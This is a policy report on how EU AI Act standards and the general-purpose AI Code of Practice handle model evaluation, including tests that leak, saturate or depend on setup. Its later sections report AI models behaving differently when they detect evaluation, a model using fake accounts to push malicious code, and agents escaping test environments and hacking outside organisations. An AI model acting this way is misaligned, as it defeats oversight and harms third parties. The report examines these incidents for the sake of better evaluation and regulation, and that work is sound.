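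Delay also does harm, because some providers will test very little without a cited standard. An imperfect bias test could be better than none, especially if the next edition follows soon. CEN-CENELEC say JTC 21 will start preparing the next edition immediately after the current one is published.

### Why the legal checks became stricter

Until 2016, the Commission treated citing a standard largely as an administrative step and published the references in the part of the Official Journal meant for information and notices. That year, in *James Elliott*, the dispute over crushed rock, the Court of Justice treated cited standards as part of EU law, partly because the Commission has a duty to monitor the drafting and check the result. The ruling makes it easier to argue that officials who approve a faulty standard have failed in that duty.

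The Commission responded by rewriting its template for standardisation requests and giving its officials guidance on what to check before citing a standard. It also began publishing each list of references as a formal decision in the legislative part of the Official Journal.

Stricter checks have caught weaknesses such as the dangerously high first step that one forestry standard allowed. They also affected AI before any standard was cited, when the Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management, could support the quality management duty in Article 17 of the AI Act. It decided the standard was unsuitable because its concept of risk and overall objective were fundamentally different from the Act's. Using a ready-made standard would have saved a lot of time, but providers could then have claimed the presumption for a management system built around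 a different idea of risk.

Reviewing draft standards causes delays, particularly at the HAS assessment. The Commission acknowledges that when it relied on outside consultants, drafts often had quality problems that led to rejection or further revision when they were considered for citation.

### An amendment that grew to thirteen standards

An attempt to amend EN 474, the series of standards on earth-moving machinery, shows how a small correction can get stuck. The account, published in October 2025, comes from CECE, the manufacturers' association, which has an interest in lighter checks.

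The problem was clause 4.12.7 of EN 474-1, the general part of the series, which requires tests of whether a machine is fit for its purpose. The manufacturers said they could not carry out these tests practically or safely. A working group rewrote the clause, and the national standards bodies approved the change. Staff at CEN and CENELEC then checked the quality of the whole document, including the clauses that nobody wanted to change, and the group spent several meetings dealing with the issues the staff raised.

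The first HAS consultant rejected the draft because it lacked requirements on functional safety, meaning the reliability of the control systems that keep a machine safe. CECE says this was a mistake, because other harmonised standards can cover that subject. A second consultant rejected the draft for different reasons. This consultant wanted the references to other standards updated throughout the series, which meant revising all thirteen parts, and wanted the new test moved into the parts on particular machines. CECE objects that CEN's editorial rules require a test that concerns more than two parts to stay in the general part.

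The manufacturers saw three options, all of them bad. They could drop the amendment and leave each company to decide how to meet a legal requirement that the manufacturers considered impossible in practice. CEN could publish the amendment despite the rejection, but the whole series might then lose its citation. Or the experts could revise all thirteen parts, which would delay adapting the series to the new Machinery Regulation.

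The second consultant's demand may have been more sensible than CECE suggests, because if one part of a series refers to an outdated standard, a maker could follow it correctly and still use a superseded test. That is a reason to update the references at the next full revision, but a weak reason to delay an unrelated change to a test that may be dangerous. The previous edition of EN 474-1 went through six amendments without anyone having to update the other parts.

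The Commission did not defend the two assessments in its reply to the Ombudsman, which concerns AI. For AI standards, it uses a different approach in which its own officials do the assessment, with help from its Joint Research Centre. In February 2025, about a dozen of these officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together. Seven officials are also registered as observers in JTC 21, so they can raise objections before a draft is finished.

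This should prevent some late surprises and contradictory rejections. But officials may end up judging drafts they advised on, and an outside consultant might find it easier than they would to say that the approach was wrong from the start.

The officials use the consultants' checklist, under which a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible. The standard's requirements should also concern the product, not the company's competence or resources. That criterion fits EN 18286 badly because it covers the quality management system that the AI Act itself requires. The checklist will matter more for the standards on accuracy and bias, which are meant to specify how to test the AI system.

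### How to correct a cited standard

Once the Commission has cited a standard, there are several ways to deal with a bad test:

| Route | Who can start it | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic review | The standards bodies, normally within five years | A decision to keep, revise or withdraw the standard |
| Amendment | The drafting committee | A better test, which gives the presumption once the Commission cites it |
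| Formal objection | A member state or the European Parliament | The Commission keeps, restricts or ends the citation |
| Common specifications | The Commission | Rules by the Commission itself, which give the presumption |

The Commission can also restrict a citation from the start, if it notices the weakness in time.

Article 11 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), the general law on European standards, governs formal objections. The objector must argue that the standard does not entirely satisfy the legal requirements it aims to cover. A researcher who finds a flaw in an AI test cannot object directly, but can try to persuade a government or the Parliament to object, or can alert the Commission, roughly as the petitions about excavators did.

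The European Commission publishes its decisions on objections on an online page, its *Notification system*. In two earlier cases, an objection about visibility from excavators and similar machines took a little over nine months, and one about wave rollers took 20 months. Two cases are too few for a reliable average, and neither figure includes the time it took for accidents to reveal the problem.

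A successful objection removes a bad test's legal effect but does not supply a better test. Excavator manufacturers waited eight and a half years for the full presumption to return. If the Commission restricted a bias test for hiring software, providers would lose the presumption for that part of the law and need other evidence of compliance. That could improve testing, because careful providers would choose better methods, but it could also mean that careless providers no longer face a definite test they could fail.

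Even a fairly smooth correction would take years. Suppose an objection took 20 months and the committee had a new draft ready for enquiry by then. If that draft moved as fast as EN 18286, which needed about a year from public draft to citation, the better test would be in place after about 32 months. The committee could save time by starting the revision before anyone objects, but the EN 474 amendment shows that this can also be slow.

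### Common specifications as a fallback

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write common specifications when the standards bodies do not deliver what it requested, or deliver something inadequate. In theory, this power is the fastest way to replace a bad test, because the Commission does not need their agreement. It also puts pressure on the standards bodies to finish their work.

The Commission has been reluctant to use its power to adopt common specifications for AI. In February 2026, after two missed deadlines, it said it had no plans to do so and might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards were unsatisfactory. Guidance can help a provider choose a test, but following it gives no presumption of conformity.

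One practical reason for this caution is that the Commission would need experts to write the tests, and many of the best candidates already sit on JTC 21. Another is copyright. If the Commission copies an international standard into a common specification, the text becomes law that everyone can read free of charge, and the standard's owner may object. Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) warns in *Common Specifications* that the Commission must choose between leaving international standards out, which would weaken global alignment, and reproducing them without compensation, which would risk legal disputes. Copyright restrictions have already kept some standards from reaching the Commission.

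Legislators have nevertheless been extending the idea to more products. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a bill on common specifications and digital paperwork, would amend seven regulations, including the one on machinery.

### The proposed reform

In October 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the 2012 regulation. It had come to see slow standard-setting as one of the ten biggest barriers in the EU's single market, according to KAN's *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) adds that the 2012 system was unclear about the legal status of standards and adapted poorly to fast-moving technologies, especially software. Adach writes for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software and expects to benefit from the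 reform.

*EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (EUbusiness, 2026) describes a proposal that would set clearer deadlines for standards and confirm common specifications as a fallback. It would also let other standards organisations contribute when a need is urgent or highly specialised. The Commission estimates that these measures would cut the average development time from six years to four, which is still long for AI, where a test can become outdated within months.

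Two of the other changes could matter more for AI testing. Companies could use interim documents to support conformity while the full standard is in development, so a new test might gain some legal weight much earlier. The danger is that fewer people will have examined it by then. The proposal would also allow wider use of technical specifications from outside the official standards bodies, under certain conditions. If a specialist group had already developed a good AI test, it might not have to wait for JTC 21 to write another version.

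The proposal would strengthen the duty of European and national standards bodies to involve small firms, civil society, academia and public authorities. It would introduce new transparency requirements and free online access to standards developed under EU law. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) also mentions a new expert centre to steer standards policy. In SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December, three business organisations welcomed the proposal's aims but called for stronger representation for small and medium-sized companies.

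The Commission also planned a package called the European Product Act, which would revise the market surveillance rules and the New Legislative Framework, the template for EU product laws. CEN and CENELEC supported revising all three together, according to their document *European Product Act*. The revisions could change how the presumption of conformity works in many sectors.

The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the new standardisation regulation, and they can change it. EU laws of this kind usually take more than a year to negotiate, so the reform will probably come too late for the AI standards that providers need by December 2027.

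## Can AI safety evaluations be fixed in a standard and stay valid?

A standard could probably fix the method of an AI safety evaluation for several years. Fixing the questions and the pass mark is riskier, except for narrow hazards that change slowly. One prominent AI test went from almost unsolved to fully solved in eight months, much less time than standards bodies need to write a standard. Some models also detect that they may be in a test, so a good result doesn't always show how they behave in use.

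These problems matter most for the pending standard on accuracy and robustness, which should support Article 15 of the AI Act. That article requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. A robust system copes with errors, faults and inconsistencies. Providers must declare in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy, but Article 15 sets no numerical thresholds.

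### What a valid test needs

A test is valid if passing it is good evidence that the product is safe in the respect tested. That takes a defined hazard, a method that others can repeat, a known link between the result and real harm, and a pass mark that somebody can justify. The small-parts cylinder for toys has all four, while an accuracy test for hiring software struggles with each:

| What the test needs | Small-parts test for toys | Accuracy test for hiring software |
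|---|---|---|
| Defined hazard | A child under three chokes on a part | Suitable applicants rank too low, but recruiters disagree about who is suitable |
| Repeatable method | The part fits in the cylinder or it doesn't | Rankings can change between runs, versions and settings |
| Known link to harm | The cylinder roughly represents a small child's throat | Recruiters' past choices may be a poor guide to who would do the job well |
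| Justified pass mark | A part that fits inside could block the throat | No obvious reason to prefer 90% to 75% |

Some AI systems are easier to test. For example, when a bench saw uses a camera to detect hands and stop the blade, the hazard is clear, and engineers can calculate how quickly the blade has to stop.

Repeating a test is harder with AI than with a toy because the same model can give different outputs to the same input, as Bisconti and Galisai explain. A laboratory can often remove this variation by fixing the random seed (the number that starts the model's random choices) and controlling the hardware and software versions. But customers may use the system on many servers, under changing loads and with frequent updates, so the laboratory result may not apply to the product they get.

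Bisconti and Galisai therefore want standards to define repeatability as the stability of measured properties. Two laboratories wouldn't need to get identical answers from the hiring software, but they should find about the same error rate. Each would measure the error rate with fixed settings, then deliberately vary the conditions and report how much the rate changed. The provider could supply a ready-made test environment so that others could easily rerun the test.

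A standard can fix an evaluation only if the tester controls the settings. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) describes a test run through another company's website, which hid the exact model version and some of the settings and could change them without notice, so nobody can replicate the test exactly. The researchers ran each condition once, and the models chose the same option in different languages only 75–83% of the time. A small firm that builds hiring software on a rented language model could face the same obstacles.

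Scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, are also often weakly linked to real harm. Bisconti and Galisai write that benchmarks often reward models for matching surface patterns, and that small changes in the data can cause large drops in performance. They argue that bias and manipulation depend on context, so testers need to try realistic scenarios instead of relying on one score.

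A test's answer key can also be wrong. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve models on 3,076 medical questions. All twelve were marked wrong on the same 107, but a review found that the recorded answer was wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of those. It found the same problem in 60 of the questions on which the four leading models disagreed. Removing all 125 questions left the ranking of the models unchanged, so the errors hardly matter for choosing the best model, but they can decide whether a model reaches a pass mark. The 125 questions are about 4% of the total, so if a standard required 97%, a model with perfect medical knowledge could fail.

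Bisconti and Galisai don't think a general AI standard can set meaningful thresholds for every sector. A miss rate that people tolerate in content moderation could be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose general standards for methods and sector standards for thresholds. A sector standard for software that sorts patients by urgency, for example, might set the minimum share of seriously ill patients that the software must find. C-type standards play a similar role for machinery.

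### A test that lasted eight months

On 25 March 2026, ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs reasoning tests for AI, announced ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model into unfamiliar games without explaining the rules or the goal. People can solve all of the games, but the leading models scored under 1% at launch, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). On 17 November, ARC Prize listed a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2.

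The first AI standard took 41 months to go from the Commission's request to citation. If a committee had chosen ARC-AGI-3 on the day it launched and moved at that pace, the Commission would cite the test in August 2029, nearly three years after a model had solved it. Even the fastest part of the process, the year EN 18286 took to go from public draft to citation, is longer than the eight months between the test's launch and a model solving it.

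ARC-AGI-3 measures the ability to learn, not safety, so a committee would have little reason to put it in a harmonised standard. Full marks also don't always mean a test has become useless. The magnet test for toys, for example, achieves its purpose if every toy passes.

Once models reach the top score on a test of dangerous abilities, the test can't show how much more dangerous the next model is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September announcement of an earlier model, reports scores at or near the maximum on several tests, including 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench and 98% on a very hard mathematics test.

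Tests of safeguards can become outdated without anyone noticing. If a standard lists 50 known ways to trick a chatbot and someone discovers a new one, every product can still pass, but passing is weaker evidence that the safeguards work. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards require periodically updated collections of realistic attacks and stresses. That requirement can stay the same while the attacks change, provided someone competent updates them.

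### The setup changes the score

GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% only with a special setup, as Faisal notes in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). If a standard specified only the questions, whoever ran the test could change this model's score by about 30 points through their choice of setup.

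The setup, or harness, is the software that shows the model each stage of the game and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's standard version lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other version uses the developer's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two for the earlier model, at different levels of reasoning effort:

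| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Developer's setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If the pass mark were 60%, this model would pass at every effort level on the developer's setup but only at maximum effort on the standard one.

OpenAI had already complained about the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% because the setup discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the fix. The company argued that a benchmark always measures the setup as well as the model. ARC Prize replied that official scores need a common approach to be comparable, but it now reports scores from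 both setups and labels them.

Both sides have a point, because the two setups measure different things. A common setup shows which model does better under equal conditions. A buyer or a safety inspector usually needs to know how the finished product behaves with the settings and extra software that the provider sells. Article 15 applies to the AI system, so the accuracy and robustness standard should at least require providers to test the configuration they sell, record it in full and test again when they change it. If the standard is also meant to give buyers results they can compare, it has to require a common setup as well, and providers will have to pay for both tests.

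### Models that notice the test

A language model, unlike a saw guard, may behave differently when it is being inspected. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from the American company Anthropic, and published its findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), also gives this figure.

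Anthropic's own audits looked for cases in which the model internally treated a situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that this happened in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic published little about how, or how much, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that information, outsiders can't tell how much to discount a good result.

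During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

A similar doubt applies to the results of an OpenAI test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The score alone can't rule out that the newer model recognised the kind of test, though it may well be safer.

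In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's researchers examined the July incident and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it acknowledged that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model reasons that it is in a simulation. That seems right, and it makes a failed test more informative than a passed one. This is awkward for harmonised standards because the presumption of conformity rewards passing.

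This doesn't affect every high-risk system. The saw's hand detector can't distinguish a test from ordinary use, but hiring software built on a language model might, especially if the test applications all look alike.

Publishing a test makes it easier for models to recognise. The Commission must disclose cited standards on request. If one contained 500 test prompts, copies would soon spread online, and AI developers train their models on large amounts of online text. The next model could have learned both the right answers and the wording that identifies the test, without anyone intending to cheat. The Iranian exam study had a similar problem because the exams and their answers were public. The study therefore treats the scores as upper limits on what the models could do without looking anything up or remembering the answers.

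Providers can also train to a published test deliberately, or simply run it after every change and keep the version that scores best. Imagine an unsafe system that has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the provider tries 20 versions, and luck affects each one independently, the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

A standard could reduce this problem by requiring records of every attempt and a final test on questions the provider hasn't seen. ARC Prize does something similar. It reports the best scores only on question sets that it keeps at least partly private, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and an academic panel audits its process. Keeping questions private limits memorisation but doesn't keep a test hard, since GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on games that ARC Prize had not released to the public.

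The EU could publish the method in the standard and leave the questions with an independent body that regularly replaces them. But most providers of listed high-risk systems assess their own products, so nobody in the current procedure has that job. The Commission would also be granting a presumption of conformity based on questions its officials hadn't checked when they cited the standard. Someone would have to make sure each new set was as hard as the last.

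### What a single try hides

In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), Google researchers tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

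Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five models had already answered wrongly, so models would fail less often on ordinary easy questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which suggests that text-only products may do better. Still, all five models would pass a test that required a score of 95% on a single try, and a buyer would learn nothing from that result about how inconsistent they are.

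The bench saw shows what such a pass mark could hide. Two hand detectors each stop the blade in 97% of trials. The first misses every hand in a dark glove, which happens to be 3% of the trials, and catches all the others. The second misses 3% of hands at random. Both pass at 95%, but a worker with dark gloves has no protection from the first detector, while everyone using the second is at some risk. If hands come near the blade 30 times, the chance that the second detector misses at least one is:

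1 − 0.97³⁰ = 60%

Repeating the same trial would expose the second detector, because its result would change, but not the first, which fails in the same way every time. To find the first detector's weakness, the tester would have to vary the gloves, lighting and angle, and then report the results for each condition separately. A good standard would require both repeated trials and varied conditions.

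The number of trials also affects how much a clean record proves. If a system has a true failure rate *p*, its chance of passing *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a perfect record. A detector that catches 100 hands out of 100 could therefore still have a true miss rate of about 3%. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 1,000, the maker needs about 3,000 trials without a miss. These figures apply to real use only if the trials resemble it.

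Bisconti and Galisai want standards to require confidence intervals for safety-related results, so that readers can see how uncertain the results are. This would also help providers show that their systems perform consistently, as Article 15 requires. A provider that ran each test only once would have little evidence of that.

### Three ways to write the standard

The people drafting the accuracy and robustness standard could fix the test and the pass mark, fix the method and leave the pass mark to the provider, or regulate only the process. For hiring software, the choices might look like this:

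| Drafting choice | Possible clause | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark and threshold | Match experienced recruiters on 90% of these 1,000 applications | The questions leak or go out of date, and 90% doesn't suit every job |
| Required method, provider's threshold | Test each application ten times in varied wording, on unseen data, and report the range | The provider sets a low pass mark |
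| Process duties alone | Write a test plan, choose a pass mark and keep the results | The provider keeps excellent records of a poor test |

A fixed benchmark is the easiest option for an authority to enforce, and it gives careless providers a definite minimum. It would suit the saw's hand detector reasonably well, because hands and blades change slowly and a committee could specify gloves, lighting, speeds and a minimum detection rate. The test would use physical trials, which a model can't memorise the way it can memorise a published list of questions. For a chatbot or hiring software, a fixed benchmark could be obsolete before the Commission cites the standard that contains it.

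Process duties last longest because they name no test at all. The public draft of EN 18286 takes this approach.

The accuracy and robustness standard had no public draft at last report, so the choice among these options isn't settled. In its 2024 brief, the Joint Research Centre expected something close to the middle option. Providers would still choose their own thresholds, but the standard would define how to measure accuracy reliably and report it. The Centre expected more specific requirements for some software that processes language or images. On robustness, it wanted the standard to describe the conditions and environments for testing, but doubted that any standard could prescribe how to measure robustness for every system.

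Required methods seem the best choice for a general standard, mainly because they make results comparable. An employer reading the instructions for use can't meaningfully compare one product's 90% with another's 75% if each provider designed its own test. With a common method, buyers and inspectors could at least see when a pass mark was low. Sector standards could then add thresholds where a committee can justify a figure.

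The methods could become too vague. A clause requiring providers to "use appropriate metrics" would in effect be a process duty, and the Joint Research Centre warned that a large number of abstract or open requirements would be highly counterproductive. The drafters would need to specify, for example, how to choose the number of repeats, which variations to try and what counts as unseen data. Bisconti and Galisai would also require a team organisationally separate from the system's developers to attack it.

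A precise method can still be wrong, as the hip simulator was when it tested only well-placed joints. Where nobody knows a safe threshold, Bisconti and Galisai suggest that providers release the system in stages and monitor it for early signs of harm. This is sensible for a system whose mistakes are reversible, but it is a poor way to find out how often a saw fails to detect a hand, because each failure could cause a permanent injury.

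### Is a basic test better than none?

A test doesn't have to be very good to be better than none, and some providers may now do almost no testing. Little is known about how providers of high-risk systems test. The most direct evidence comes from the small set of interviews by Kilian and colleagues, in which companies were unsure what evidence would be enough.

Kelly and colleagues provide better evidence that a simple test could find weak products. They scored 12 of their models in two ways. When a model had to succeed at least once in several attempts, all 12 scored between 98.5% and 100%. When it had to succeed consistently, the scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. A provider that tried a few examples until they worked could easily think that the weakest model was as good as the best. Asking easy questions several times, which requires no new science, would have revealed the difference.

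This is a strong reason to require repeated trials in the first edition of the standard, even if the drafters can't agree on a pass mark. The main risk is that a basic test would give providers more legal protection than it justifies. A provider could pass it, claim the presumption of conformity for all of Article 15 and do nothing more.

The drafters can limit that risk by requiring the repeated trials but stating in Annex ZA that following the clause covers only the measurement of accuracy, not whether the result is good enough. An authority could then challenge a poor result without first rebutting a presumption. But providers would gain less from following the standard, and because it is voluntary, some of those with the weakest testing might not use it.

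## How are general-purpose AI models evaluated without a presumption?

Most evaluation for catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, concerns general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. No harmonised standard covers these models. The Commission had not requested one by 21 October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline, and there is no sign of a request since. Providers can instead follow a voluntary Code of Practice. Its testing provisions are stricter than those in EN 18286, but following it gives no presumption of conformity.

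### What a provider gains from the code

The AI Act's strictest duties for models apply to those with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if its developer used more than 10²⁵ basic calculations to train it. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate such a model with methods that reflect the state of the art, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. Under Articles 53 and 55, a provider has three ways to show that it complies:

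| Route | Available now? | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a cited harmonised standard | No | The Commission must presume compliance with the duties the standard covers |
| Follow the Code of Practice | Yes | The provider may rely on the code to show compliance |
| Use another method | Yes | The provider must show the Commission that the method is adequate |

Recital 41 of the European Union's 2026 amending regulation states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and do not give a presumption of conformity. Legislators therefore saw no strict need for the Commission to approve a code by formal decision, and removed its power to do so. Under Article 56, the Commission still assesses whether a code is adequate, and providers can rely on one it finds adequate.

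Suppose a company asks its new model 200 questions about dangerous viruses, gets few useful answers and concludes that the risk is low. If a cited standard prescribed that test, the Commission would need evidence that the company had broken the law anyway. Under the code, the Commission can ask why the company didn't use a more demanding test, and the company has to justify its choice.

The practical difference may be smaller than the legal one. The European Commission describes codes and harmonised standards as similar tools, apart from the presumption. It also tells providers, on its web page *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), that they "can rely on" the safety chapter to comply. Officials would find it awkward to fine a company that had followed that advice carefully. Article 101 also requires them to take commitments under a code into account when they set a fine.

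Most leading Western developers have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A Commission page quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering lists Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and Anthropic has also signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

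A company that doesn't sign the code can use other methods, as the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The overview is by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. But the company probably can't ignore the code. The Commission's AI Office supervises these models, and it expects providers to sign the code or comply with its three chapters another way, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. That article is by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers.

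### What the safety chapter requires

Unlike EN 18286, the Safety and Security chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess. These are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, loss of human control over the model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks.

Signatories to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) recognise that they will often have to use methods that are "at least the state of the art", but the chapter doesn't prescribe particular tests. They also accept that evaluation continues over the whole life of a model, and that they must keep checking whether their safeguards work.

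The most technical demand is elicitation, or getting a model to show the most it can do. A test that asks a dangerous question once, in plain words, can make a capable model look harmless. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the rule that signatories must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that reduce the chance of the model deceiving its testers. The effort must match what likely attackers could manage. A tester might give the model more time to reason, connect it to software tools or train it further on the dangerous task.

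Repeated attempts can matter a great deal. If a model solves a step in making a weapon on 20% of its tries, the chance that it succeeds at least once in five is:

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

An attacker may need only one success, so the higher figure is often the relevant one.

Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the kinds of access they may need, including the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. That version matters because a model that refuses every dangerous request may still contain dangerous knowledge, which someone could get by stealing the model and removing the refusals. The public draft of EN 18286, by contrast, makes outside review optional.

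Between full evaluations, signatories run lighter tests at set points, for example after a certain amount of training. For their most capable models, they must normally update their report to the AI Office at least every six months.

### Wording that raises the duty, and wording that lowers it

Several phrases in the code let the duty grow as practice improves, without anyone having to amend the text. Most of them come with an exception:

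| Subject | What can raise the duty | What lets a provider do less |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | "At least the state of the art" | A less advanced method is enough if it conclusively rules out the risk |
| Elicitation | Effort must match that of likely attackers | The provider first decides who those attackers are |
| Outside evaluators | They must be qualified and independent | The model is similarly safe to an earlier one, or the provider can't find an evaluator |
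| Repetition | Evaluation continues throughout the model's life | Some of the repeated tests can be light |

The exception for methods is sensible. If a small model fails school-level biology, an expensive trial isn't needed to find out whether it can design a virus. The word "conclusively" also sets a strict standard, at least as written.

The exemption for similarly safe models could apply often because companies frequently release new versions of their models. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article on Kris Yotam's wiki, explains that the comparison relies on benchmark scores and features such as the model's architecture. Usually only the developer has that information, so developers will mostly compare new models with their own earlier ones.

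Small differences could add up unnoticed if a company compares each model only with the one before. If each model is 10% better than the last at finding security flaws, the fifth successor to a model that outsiders tested would be 61% better than that model (1.1⁵ = 1.61). The AI Office could prevent this by requiring a comparison with the last model that outsiders evaluated.

The other exemption depends on how many evaluators are available. In July 2026 the AI Office presented plans to score evaluators on qualifications and independence, and experts from 19 organisations discussed the proposal. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says that evaluators should be free from the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence. Strict criteria would make evaluations more trustworthy, but they could leave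 fewer qualified evaluators and make it easier for a provider to say it found none. A public list of qualified evaluators would make that excuse harder to use.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. It can now demand information, obtain access to a model to test it and order the provider to reduce a risk. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026).

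| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
| 10 August | Detailed rules on model evaluations and fines enter into force |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |
| 9 October | The Commission's scientific panel holds a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents |
| 14 October | Euronews reports an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic |
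| November | News emerges that the Commission has asked both companies for more details |

More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received the August requests, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Many of the questions concerned copyright. According to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, developers of some of the most advanced models also had to explain how they prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor use. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send another request and then fine it for failing to reply.

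The case against OpenAI and Anthropic follows two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on the Euronews report.

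It is disputed whether the AI Act covers such incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the labs' tests. It doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which might help the Commission argue that the Act applies, although nobody intended these tests to reach the real world. If these lawyers are right, the Commission can't enforce all of the code's commitments on evaluation during development.

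The Commission has since asked how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and how the companies changed their risk assessments. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also wants information on reports that new models are harder to monitor. There is no sign that it has fined a model provider or published its own evaluation.

### Do signatories comply?

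No official assessment of signatories' compliance seems to be public. The closest substitute is the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison of the code's wording with the practices of eight companies. For example, the institute notes that some of the results for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on weapons-related tests counted the best of five attempts. Such a comparison can reveal missing tests, but not whether a company ran the reported ones well. The institute's comparison also predates the enforcement powers and includes companies that were not bound by the code.

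In an open letter this autumn, three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complained that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. According to Uuk, they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results.

That would require staff, and the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. That makes roughly two to seven staff per provider, and each provider may release several models a year. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the letter, to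 increase the staff supervising these models to at least 160 by 2030.

### Evaluators inside the companies

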